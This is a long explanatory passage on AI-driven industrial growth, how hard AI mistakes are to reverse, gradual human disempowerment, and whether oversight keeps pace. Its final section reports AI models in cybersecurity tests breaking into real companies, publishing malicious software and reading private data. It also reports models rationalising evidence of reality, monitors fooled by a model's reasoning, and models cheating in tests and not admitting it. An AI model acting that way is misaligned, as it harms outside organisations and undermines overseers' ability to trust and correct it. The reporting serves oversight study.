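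A toy economy that makes only machines and steel shows how this works. Making $1 of machines a year requires 80 cents' worth of equipment in the machine shops and 50 cents' worth of steel a year. Making $1 of steel a year requires $1 worth of equipment in the mills, so the steel for the machines requires another 50 cents' worth of equipment, bringing the total to $1.30. If every new machine goes into making more machines and steel, the stock of equipment grows at a continuous rate of 1 ÷ 1.30, or 77% a year, and doubles in about 11 months. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, the rate falls to 67% and doubling takes just over a year.

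This example leaves out labour. In the real economy, a company that doubled its machines would have nobody to run half of them, so there is little reason to build machines that fast. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment. Binder assumes that AI can do all the work people do, then adds robots and computer chips, which take the place of workers, to the list of things the economy has to build.

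In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) analyzes 402 American industries using tables from 2017. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year with no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace the workers. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as he expects, the growth rate would change little, because they make up a small part of total output. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

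That figure is for an economy that already specialises in making machines. Today's economy makes more consumer goods and services, such as sofas and haircuts, and fewer machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the shift between the two while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. He measures the size of the economy by energy production, because everything needs energy and it is the slowest essential sector to expand. Under plausible assumptions, energy production would take about four to five years to double, and roughly half as long to double again.

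Growth could be faster if companies redesigned production. Part 3 considers what they would do differently if labour were almost free. They could close their offices and stop buying machines that last 30 years, since the economy would have grown far beyond such machines for most of their lives. They could even go back to old methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which is a good trade when robots are cheap and machinery limits growth. Binder's central estimate with such changes is a doubling every four to eight months.

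| Assumption | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| Methods of 2017, all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Methods of 2017, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Methods of 2017, no fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Today's economy as the starting point, half of output reinvested, half-year construction delay | 4.3 years for energy, then 2.3 years |
| Methods redesigned for cheap labour | 4 to 8 months |

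Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in growth over a decade. In ten years, an economy that doubles every year becomes 1,024 times as large, while one that doubles every six years becomes only 3.2 times as large. Forethought says the last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

But the thousandfold figure leaves out the slow start. In the fourth row of the table, energy production would be 4 times its present level after 6.6 years. After ten years, it would be about 11 times its present level if every later doubling also took 2.3 years, or about 16 times if later doublings took 20 months. Either would still be by far the fastest growth in history, but much less than a thousandfold increase.

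### The robots of 2026

Such rapid change has not started yet. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the standard figures. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the number of industrial robots in use rose 9% to 5 million in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. At 9% a year, the number would double again in eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and 354,000 of them were in China. The IFR expects installations to grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

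The average price of an industrial robot is already close to what the optimists need. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the market for industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 a robot if that covers the 542,000 installed in 2024. But most of these are arms that repeat a programmed movement. Binder argues that they lack good enough control, since industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than people for over half a century. If he is right, better AI could make a large difference without much better hardware.

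Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a tiny base. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (Yang, 2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, while more than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. So manufacturers received about 3,000 humanoids in half a year, compared with more than 600,000 conventional robots in 2025. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives Counterpoint's total for the first nine months as more than 38,000. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that most of the latest growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

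Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are being shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) quotes one count of 19,100 for the first half of the year and another of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's figure above 40,000, and that manufacturers were still trying the robots out on factory lines.

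The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour. The arithmetic is correct, since six weeks is about a thousand hours, but it assumes that the robot can do the whole job, and general-purpose robots have not yet been shown to do unfamiliar work reliably.

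In an analysis that Binder cites, Epoch AI found that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. If about 55,000 ship in 2026, reaching even 5 million would require shipments to slightly more than triple every year. Shipments grew faster than that in the first half of 2026, but entertainers and universities will not buy millions of robots, so growth on that scale would require robots that factories want.

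### Why it could take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their argument that invention, product development and adoption are separate steps applies especially to factories. Owners who first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little because they kept the old layout, in which one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations opened, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their staff.

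Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the need for real-world experience limits how quickly AI can learn to do risky work. A developer can't discover every way a self-driving car might fail by simulating roads, and can't let cars crash repeatedly on real roads to find the rest. Much of what skilled workers know is tacit, meaning that they can't fully explain it. A welder may hear that a weld is going wrong without being able to describe the sound. An AI system can learn such knowledge only from practice or recordings, and both take time.

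Binder replies that he expects AI workers to spread less like a new machine and more like skilled labourers, who can take up existing jobs without anyone redesigning the factory. He also thinks slow adoption would only delay the change, and that a delay of a few years is negligible next to the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do all human work.

The first reply partly supports the one-year estimate, which assumes that factories keep their current methods, but not the estimate of four to eight months, which requires companies to rebuild almost everything. The second reply is true if the question is whether an industrial explosion ever happens, but a delay of ten or twenty years would greatly affect whether people have time to respond.

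Economists' weak-link models extend Amdahl's law to the whole economy. If goods need many inputs in roughly fixed proportions, an abundance of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In software, for example, one study discussed in *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found that AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases.

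Binder uses the same law to defend his conclusion. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, those freed from the other 19 could move to it. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the last tasks. So the two sides can agree on the model and still disagree about which tasks remain. Binder's argument works only for tasks that go faster with more people, such as inspecting welds. Extra workers can't shorten a five-year drug trial or the month that some concrete needs to harden.

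Researchers also disagree about how much physical inputs would limit growth. In Binder's model, energy supply takes years to double even when factories can be ready within months and run around the clock. He expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, but he thinks solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could replace fossil fuels, though growth would be slower. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ores would hardly slow the rest of the economy.

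History gives this some support. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research that found land rents were close to flat after 1750, even as population, wages and capital grew quickly. Before the Industrial Revolution, land supplied food, fuel and fodder for draught animals, so a growing economy might have been expected to run short of it. Rents probably stayed flat because coal had replaced much of what land had provided. A bottleneck that seems fixed may therefore be one that nobody has yet had enough reason to get around. The switch to coal took generations, though, so it is weak evidence that an economy could get around its bottlenecks in a few years.

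Advanced chips could be a more serious constraint than ore. They barely affect Binder's growth rate because they make up a small share of output. But only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and a shortage of those machines could hold up every robot that needs a powerful chip. Binder's model of the transition divides the economy into 71 sectors, so a shortage within one of them could fail to show up in the results. More money would eventually expand production, but there is disagreement about how soon.

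Permits may slow growth more than a shortage of any material. In his calculation of the fastest growth, Binder assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delays and that builders match the fastest construction times anyone has achieved. Large factories currently take six months at best and usually one to two years. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken almost five years from its request to join the grid until it began operating. With delays like that, energy production could not double on Binder's schedule, however many robots were available to build power stations.

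Binder doubts that governments would resist robot factories for long, since any country that allowed them would soon be much richer than its neighbours. This is a prediction about politics, which the input-output tables can't support. Nor can the tables show how much of their output companies would reinvest. Reinvesting half would be a great change for a country that consumes four-fifths of what it produces, and companies will build factories only if they expect demand for the goods. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

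Critics who say that fast physical growth would need new science, or that the world lacks the minerals, have to explain what is wrong with Binder's tables. Most of the gap between estimates of one year and several decades seems to come from the assumptions he makes before using the tables: that AI and robots can do nearly all physical work at a reasonable cost, that owners reinvest at least half of what they produce, and that governments let them build at record speed.

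The first of these is the easiest to track. If robots were beginning to reproduce themselves, the human labour needed to make each one would fall steeply, including labour at the mines, foundries and chip plants that supply the parts. A company that doubled its output by hiring twice as many people would have no such feedback loop, because each robot would still take as much labour to make. Robot makers could start publishing the hours of labour per robot now.

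## What would make the change hard to reverse?

A change can be fast and still easy to undo. A phone maker can send new software to a hundred million phones overnight and restore the old version the next day, and California took back Waymo's permission to use its freeways within a week. Slow changes can also be permanent, as with the great auk, a flightless seabird that people hunted for centuries before killing the last known pair in 1844, and that nobody has been able to bring back. So even if AI speeds up technology enormously, whether the mistakes last will depend on what stops people from going back.

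### Five obstacles to going back

The simplest obstacle is that nobody can recall an AI model once others have copied it. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A developer can switch off a dangerous model if it has kept the weights private, but if it has published them, it can't delete the thousands of copies on other people's disks. Knowledge is even harder to recall. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

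Some things make their own copies, unlike a file, which does nothing until somebody runs it. In 1935 Australian scientists released cane toads to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads had little effect on the beetles and spread across the north of the country, where there are now probably more than 200 million. If a population doubles every year, it can recover from the killing of nine animals in ten in only about three years and four months. A computer worm that doubled every hour would recover from the same loss in under three and a half hours.

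People can also come to depend on something they are technically free to switch off. The British scholar David Collingridge described how this happened with electricity. Planners expected demand to grow, so they built extra power stations to be safe. Customers used more electricity because it was plentiful, and the planners then felt justified in building more. Collingridge called this a "hedging circle", as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Each step looked prudent but made it more expensive to choose a different system later.

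Concentrated power is hard to reverse because the people who hold it can block attempts to take it from them. But they have usually needed many other people to cooperate. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. Forethought considers a scenario in which a small group stages a coup and then uses obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. Far fewer soldiers and officials would then be in a position to refuse to cooperate.

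Finally, the damage may be complete before anyone can respond. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The software was easy to stop once staff had found the fault, but this took about 45 minutes in all, and by then the firm had lost more than $400 million. Stopping the software didn't recover the money, and the firm agreed to a takeover before the end of the year.

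### Collingridge's dilemma

People could avoid most of these traps if they saw the harm coming, but Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they usually can't. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies have invested in the technology, customers have arranged their lives around it, and both resist changing it.

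Leaded petrol is a good example of a change that was hard to reverse. It went on sale in 1923, and in the 1930s one leading scientist's findings set a limit for safe exposure to lead that turned out to be wrong. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma is worse for AI, because companies keep deploying it in critical services where people may notice a problem only after serious harm. Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma by choosing technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and by keeping alternatives available. He distrusted projects such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle, which had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure.

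A large AI data centre has all four of those features. The model running inside it is much easier to change, since a developer can replace it with an older one in an afternoon. But going back to an older model only helps if customers can still work with it, or without any model. For many jobs, the alternative to an AI system is a person who still knows how to do the work, and an employer that lays off all such people loses that alternative.

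### What happens during a six-month review

Suppose a government notices a worrying capability in AI systems and takes six months to decide what to do. If the capability doubles once a year, it will have grown 1.4-fold by then. If it doubles every three months, it will have grown fourfold, and if it doubles every month, 64-fold. Something that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a review of L months. Halving the doubling time therefore squares the growth factor, so a fourfold increase becomes sixteenfold. To keep growth to 1.4-fold when the doubling time is a month, the government would have to decide in about two weeks.

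Rapid development can produce lock-in even when the technology itself would be easy to withdraw. Officials end up ruling on a system that its developer has already replaced. Meanwhile, more companies have reorganised around the newer one, which gives them a reason to oppose a ban. Even specialists have trouble keeping up, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when OpenAI's models beat Zero Energy, the test network it had spent five months building.

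The arithmetic works best for things one can count, such as robots, customers or copies of a program. It is harder to apply to danger, because nobody knows whether a model trained with four times the effective compute is four times as dangerous or only slightly more so. The arithmetic also suggests that governments would have more time to respond to changes in the physical world. If the stock of robots took about a year to double, a six-month review would not be a disaster.

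### The price of an irreversible mistake

Economists have a way to value the chance to change one's mind. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner deciding whether to allow building in a wilderness. If she preserves it this year, she can still allow building next year, but if she allows building now, she can't restore the wilderness. Waiting has extra value if she expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, even if she doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment.

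Suppose releasing a new AI system has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 200. Waiting a year means losing 2 but finding out whether the release would bring the gain or the loss.

| Choice | If the system is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release now, with no way to stop it | +10 | −200 | −11 |
| Wait a year, then release only if safe | +8 | −2 | +7 |
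| Release now, able to stop it at a loss of 5 | +10 | −5 | +8.5 |

With a 10% chance of danger, waiting is clearly better than releasing the system at once if the release is irreversible. But if the developer could stop the system at a loss of 5, releasing it at once would be better.

Releasing the system immediately makes sense only if the expected harm is less than 2, the loss from waiting. If the system can't be stopped, the chance of danger must be below 1%, because 1% of 200 is 2. If it can be stopped reliably, the chance only has to be below 40%, because 40% of 5 is also 2. A developer that can undo its mistakes can therefore accept a much higher chance of danger than one that can't.

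The example makes waiting look better than it often is, because it assumes that the developer will learn the answer within the year. Collingridge argued that people often learn what a technology does only by using it. If the developer learns nothing during the year, it has lost 2 and faces the same choice as before. Waiting periods for new models have the same weakness unless somebody runs useful tests in the meantime. A small trial that people can stop is often better than waiting or a full release, because it provides real experience without the risk of a large loss. But some dangers appear only at full scale, as when thousands of companies rely on the same model.

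### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to seize power. Governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies partly because they needed staff. If AI does their work better and more cheaply, that reason to look after people weakens. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, extends the argument to decision-making, art and companionship.

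Losses of human control in business, government and culture could reinforce one another. Companies that run on AI could grow rich and lobby for rules that suit them, officials could rely on AI to draft and apply those rules, and people surrounded by AI-made material could come to see the arrangement as normal. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because each company hands over decisions to AI to keep up with its competitors. People would also lose ways to resist, since strikes don't work when employers no longer need the workers.

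*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to the human owners of companies, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. According to the notes, most people could lose a great deal of influence, but power is more likely to concentrate in a small elite than to be lost by everyone. It is hard to see why the few dozen people in charge of leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control, especially if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. The notes rate the disempowerment of all humans, despite AI reliably doing what people intend, as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people intend.

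A common argument is that competition could put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies each ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible, but one also requires that its human managers stay in charge. The other company has more options and will tend to win. This pressure is real, but governments can limit it by imposing the same requirement on both companies.

A different objection is that people will fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit's account because its feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects movements, countermovements and perhaps serious conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Similarly,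 fear of losing control to AI could provoke a political upheaval that nobody could have predicted from technical progress alone.

Jedlička is probably right that a smooth slide is unlikely, and the critical notes add that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. But both objections depend on when people respond, because workers and voters have the most influence while the economy and the state still need them. The claim that humans will own the capital is also only partly reassuring, since many people own very little. For them, a lasting loss of influence to other people could be about as hard to reverse as a loss to machines.

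### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought describes a way for a country to gain lasting dominance without attacking anyone. At present, economies grow roughly exponentially, so two that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If AI could turn output into more labour, and that labour into more output, larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

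Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and a growth rate of 10% a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40% and a rate of 6.7%. The leader's share rises to 67% after five years, 86% after nine, and 98% shortly before the ten-year mark. At ten years the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, but its share would be overwhelming well before then.

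The leader must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could form a larger bloc by trading with one another. The US has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

The main weakness in the argument is that a leader has to discover new technologies, while others can copy them, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If an American AI taught workers in Germany to build better robots in German factories, the robots and much of the know-how would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading,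 which would mean blocking sales that its own companies wanted to make.

Even a temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the remaining energy, and other countries could not undo that by copying its technology later. This is highly speculative because nobody has the space industry it would require.

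Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to one country dominating the others. In the forum discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that the US economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the US can't dominate either. Even a poor state can threaten unacceptable damage if it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. To remove that threat, an attacker would have to destroy all the state's weapons at once, disable the networks that control them, or build defences that stop its missiles. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that one missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed a single submarine could fail.

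Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought piece, conceded that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would eventually give the leader the technology to disarm a rival. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large AI lead could let a state disarm a rival. Deterrence seems likely to hold if rivals have time to build quieter submarines and better decoys, but a very fast advance might not leave them enough time. However, deterrence mainly protects a state's territory and government. It is much less clear that a country would risk nuclear war over its shrinking share of world trade.

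### Technologies that people did roll back

Governments have sometimes brought a technology under control after it had spread widely. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were releasing chlorine that destroys the ozone layer. By then CFCs were in homes around the world. Governments still agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, later agreed to phase them out, and have ended nearly all production.

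Several things made this possible. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes. Scientists could measure the damage. CFCs also don't reproduce, so closing the factories cut off the supply. Even so, the gases last for decades, and scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s. The treaty also came 13 years after the warning, and something that doubled every year would have grown about 8,000-fold in that time.

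Biologists acted earlier with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread, so in 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed on rules for resuming most of the work, such as using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. The precaution was also reversible, and the authorities relaxed the rules as evidence of safety grew.

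*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the control of such research partly to public funding, which lets agencies impose conditions, and partly to the small, closely connected group of scientists involved. No industry depended on the technique yet. The article also says that success is hard to judge, because the absence of disaster after the experiments went ahead could mean that the rules worked, that the danger was never serious, or that everyone was lucky.

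Frontier AI development has some of the same advantages, because only a few companies can do it and they need huge numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. But the article lists AI among the hardest technologies to control, because the term covers many activities with different risks, and a rule can easily cover too many of them or too few. With CFCs, it helped most that closing the factories stopped production, but closing an AI developer wouldn't stop people from copying weights that were already published. The precedents therefore suggest that a dangerous model would be easier to stop before its release than to withdraw afterwards.

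### When delay does the lasting harm

Caution can also cause harm that no later change of policy can undo. The same article compares nuclear power with coal. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards and was projected to cause about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. Wherever fear of accidents led a country to burn coal instead of building reactors, caution probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

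The OECD adds that a precaution may require specialised equipment that has no other use, so the money spent on it cannot be recovered if the danger turns out not to exist. Delaying a medical treatment can also lead to deaths. In the worked example, waiting would have no value if the year's delay caused a loss of 9 instead of 2, and the loss could be even higher for a treatment that would have saved thousands of patients. The case for waiting is much stronger before publishing the weights of a model that can break into company networks than before starting a drug trial that doctors can halt.

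## Is human oversight keeping up today?

To oversee an AI agent, people have to see what it does, understand it in time to act, and be able to stop it and repair the result. In 2026, oversight of frontier models fell short on each of these requirements at least once. Models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and the models' developers didn't notice for months. The known damage was limited, though, and some of the most capable models now cheat very rarely in tests.

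### From writing code to reviewing it

Someone who writes a program understands most of it by the time it works, but when an agent writes it, a person has to read the code to understand it. At Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 90% of the code, engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code in spring 2026 as in 2024, and 45 times as much in the third quarter. If checking one engineer's daily output took a colleague half an hour in 2024, the same check would take four hours at the spring rate and 22 and a half hours at the third-quarter rate. The company can let finished code wait for a reviewer, which gives up much of the speed, or it can check each line less carefully.

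Faster output also makes mistakes harder to stop and repair. An agent can finish a job overnight, before a reviewer opens the log. If other agents have built on a faulty change before anyone finds it, removing it can break their work too.

Agents leave a far more complete record than people do, but there are soon too many records for people to read. In one search of its own records, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, and the first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Claude, rather than people, read those 9.2 million, which would have taken one person working full time about 77 years at a minute each.

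People don't have to read all the code an AI writes. Automatic tests catch many errors, and AI reviewers can check every line, so people can focus on changes to security or training. This works as long as the tests cover what can go wrong and the AI reviewers catch what the AI author missed.

### Tests that reached real companies

In capture the flag, a common kind of cybersecurity test, a model with its usual safeguards off has to find a secret on a fictional company's machine.

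On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. In August the company came across a batch of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January.

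The security company Irregular had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. What happened next differed from case to case:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Four separate runs attacked the same company, and in one of them the model copied users' details and deleted an account.
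- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public repository, having concluded that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Fifteen real systems installed the software. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that routinely examine new software. The repository removed it within an hour, but the model also got into one firm's live database.
- **An unreleased research model** lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target, decided that the internet was a sealed replica, and broke into a real company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company as real.
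- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. It tried seven more times. It also entered an outside organisation's machine, which it took for part of the exercise, changed the settings and read one person's private information.

A company can repair some of this. It can reset its settings, replace stolen passwords and restore a deleted account if it has a backup, but nobody can undo the reading of private information.

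Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a person watching would have had time to step in. But Anthropic found the first three cases about three months after the earliest of them, and the January case about seven months after it happened. The two organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, involving its model Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular that had given the model internet access. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed person who said the model had changed the hacked company's internal systems. It is unclear from the August accounts how the model understood its situation or whether the company could reverse the changes. Meta promised a report after its investigation.

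Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, again through an internet connection that Irregular had not meant to provide. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real company (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). According to Google, the model treated the three sites as part of the test and stopped each time it identified one as a real company's (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026), so there would be little to repair.

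Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July. Google informed the three companies but confirmed the break-ins publicly only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them. The public therefore knows about these events partly because some developers chose to look for them and disclose what they found, and partly because a newspaper found out.

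Anthropic believes, probably correctly, that none of its four cases would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But better isolation isn't enough on its own, because useful agents need internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its own tests and found that some had directed "sustained, potentially harmful activity" at real people and organisations. One agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

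### Bad setup or bad behaviour?

In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had followed instructions that were wrong about the internet. In September, after studying the first three cases in depth, Anthropic instead called the behaviour misaligned. It found that the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and explained away evidence that their surroundings were real.

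The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Researchers showed each result the model had received during its run to a fresh copy, without the context. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified the system as real at only about 1% of its steps.

The researchers then replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the software, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of the replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing there.

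Reminders also wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it, just before it acted, to stay within its task, but in only 40% when they reminded it three steps earlier. The original run had almost 1,900 steps, so a rule given at the start could be a very weak safeguard.

The research model's decision to stop, which seemed encouraging in July, may have been lucky, because in replays from that point it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Instructions that offered a penalty-free way to abandon a broken test worked much better, and the model took that option in every replay that began when its target disappeared. A firm note that access was prohibited also stopped Opus 4.7 completely.

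In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. Its investigators worked mainly from the models' actions and written reasoning, so a model that hid what it was doing would have been much harder to catch.

Newer models also did better in a simulated test with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

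AI reviewers had mixed results. Anthropic's newest monitors, which can halt a model while it is working, reliably caught the behaviour in these cases. A different monitor, which reads the records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation and concluded that no harm was being done. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. An AI reviewer that reads another model's reasoning can therefore repeat that model's mistakes. In October METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in a leading company's monitoring of its own agents, which the company has since extended.

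### How often models cheat

The break-ins occurred in a handful of runs among many thousands, so they are weak evidence of how often models break rules. AISI measured the rate in its cyber tests, where it counted any action that the rules banned or that fell outside the task as cheating. Every model it tested tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

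Asking the models about cheating afterwards was a poor check. AISI found that they did not consistently admit to it and that they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

More recent figures come from the security startup Gray Swan, which launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated:

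| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In Gray Swan's tests, the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. AISI ran different tests, so its rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's, but its explanation may apply to both. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is. Gray Swan's results fit that view, because the model that cheated least, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also very capable and broke into AISI's hardest test network every time.

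Even a low rate of cheating can leave many bad results for people to catch. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of 10,000 jobs, someone would have to find 80 bad results among 9,920 good ones. Ordinary jobs may prompt less cheating than Gray Swan's scenarios, in which case the number would be lower. But it would be higher if a company chose one of the models at the bottom of the table.

### Flaws that pass to the next model

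So far, each fault has belonged to one model doing one job. A model that helps build its successor could also pass its faults on. If it writes training examples, the successor may learn bad habits from them. If it writes the tests, they may miss faults that it also has. If it writes the training code, a bug may reward the wrong behaviour, for example by giving full marks to a model that alters its own test.

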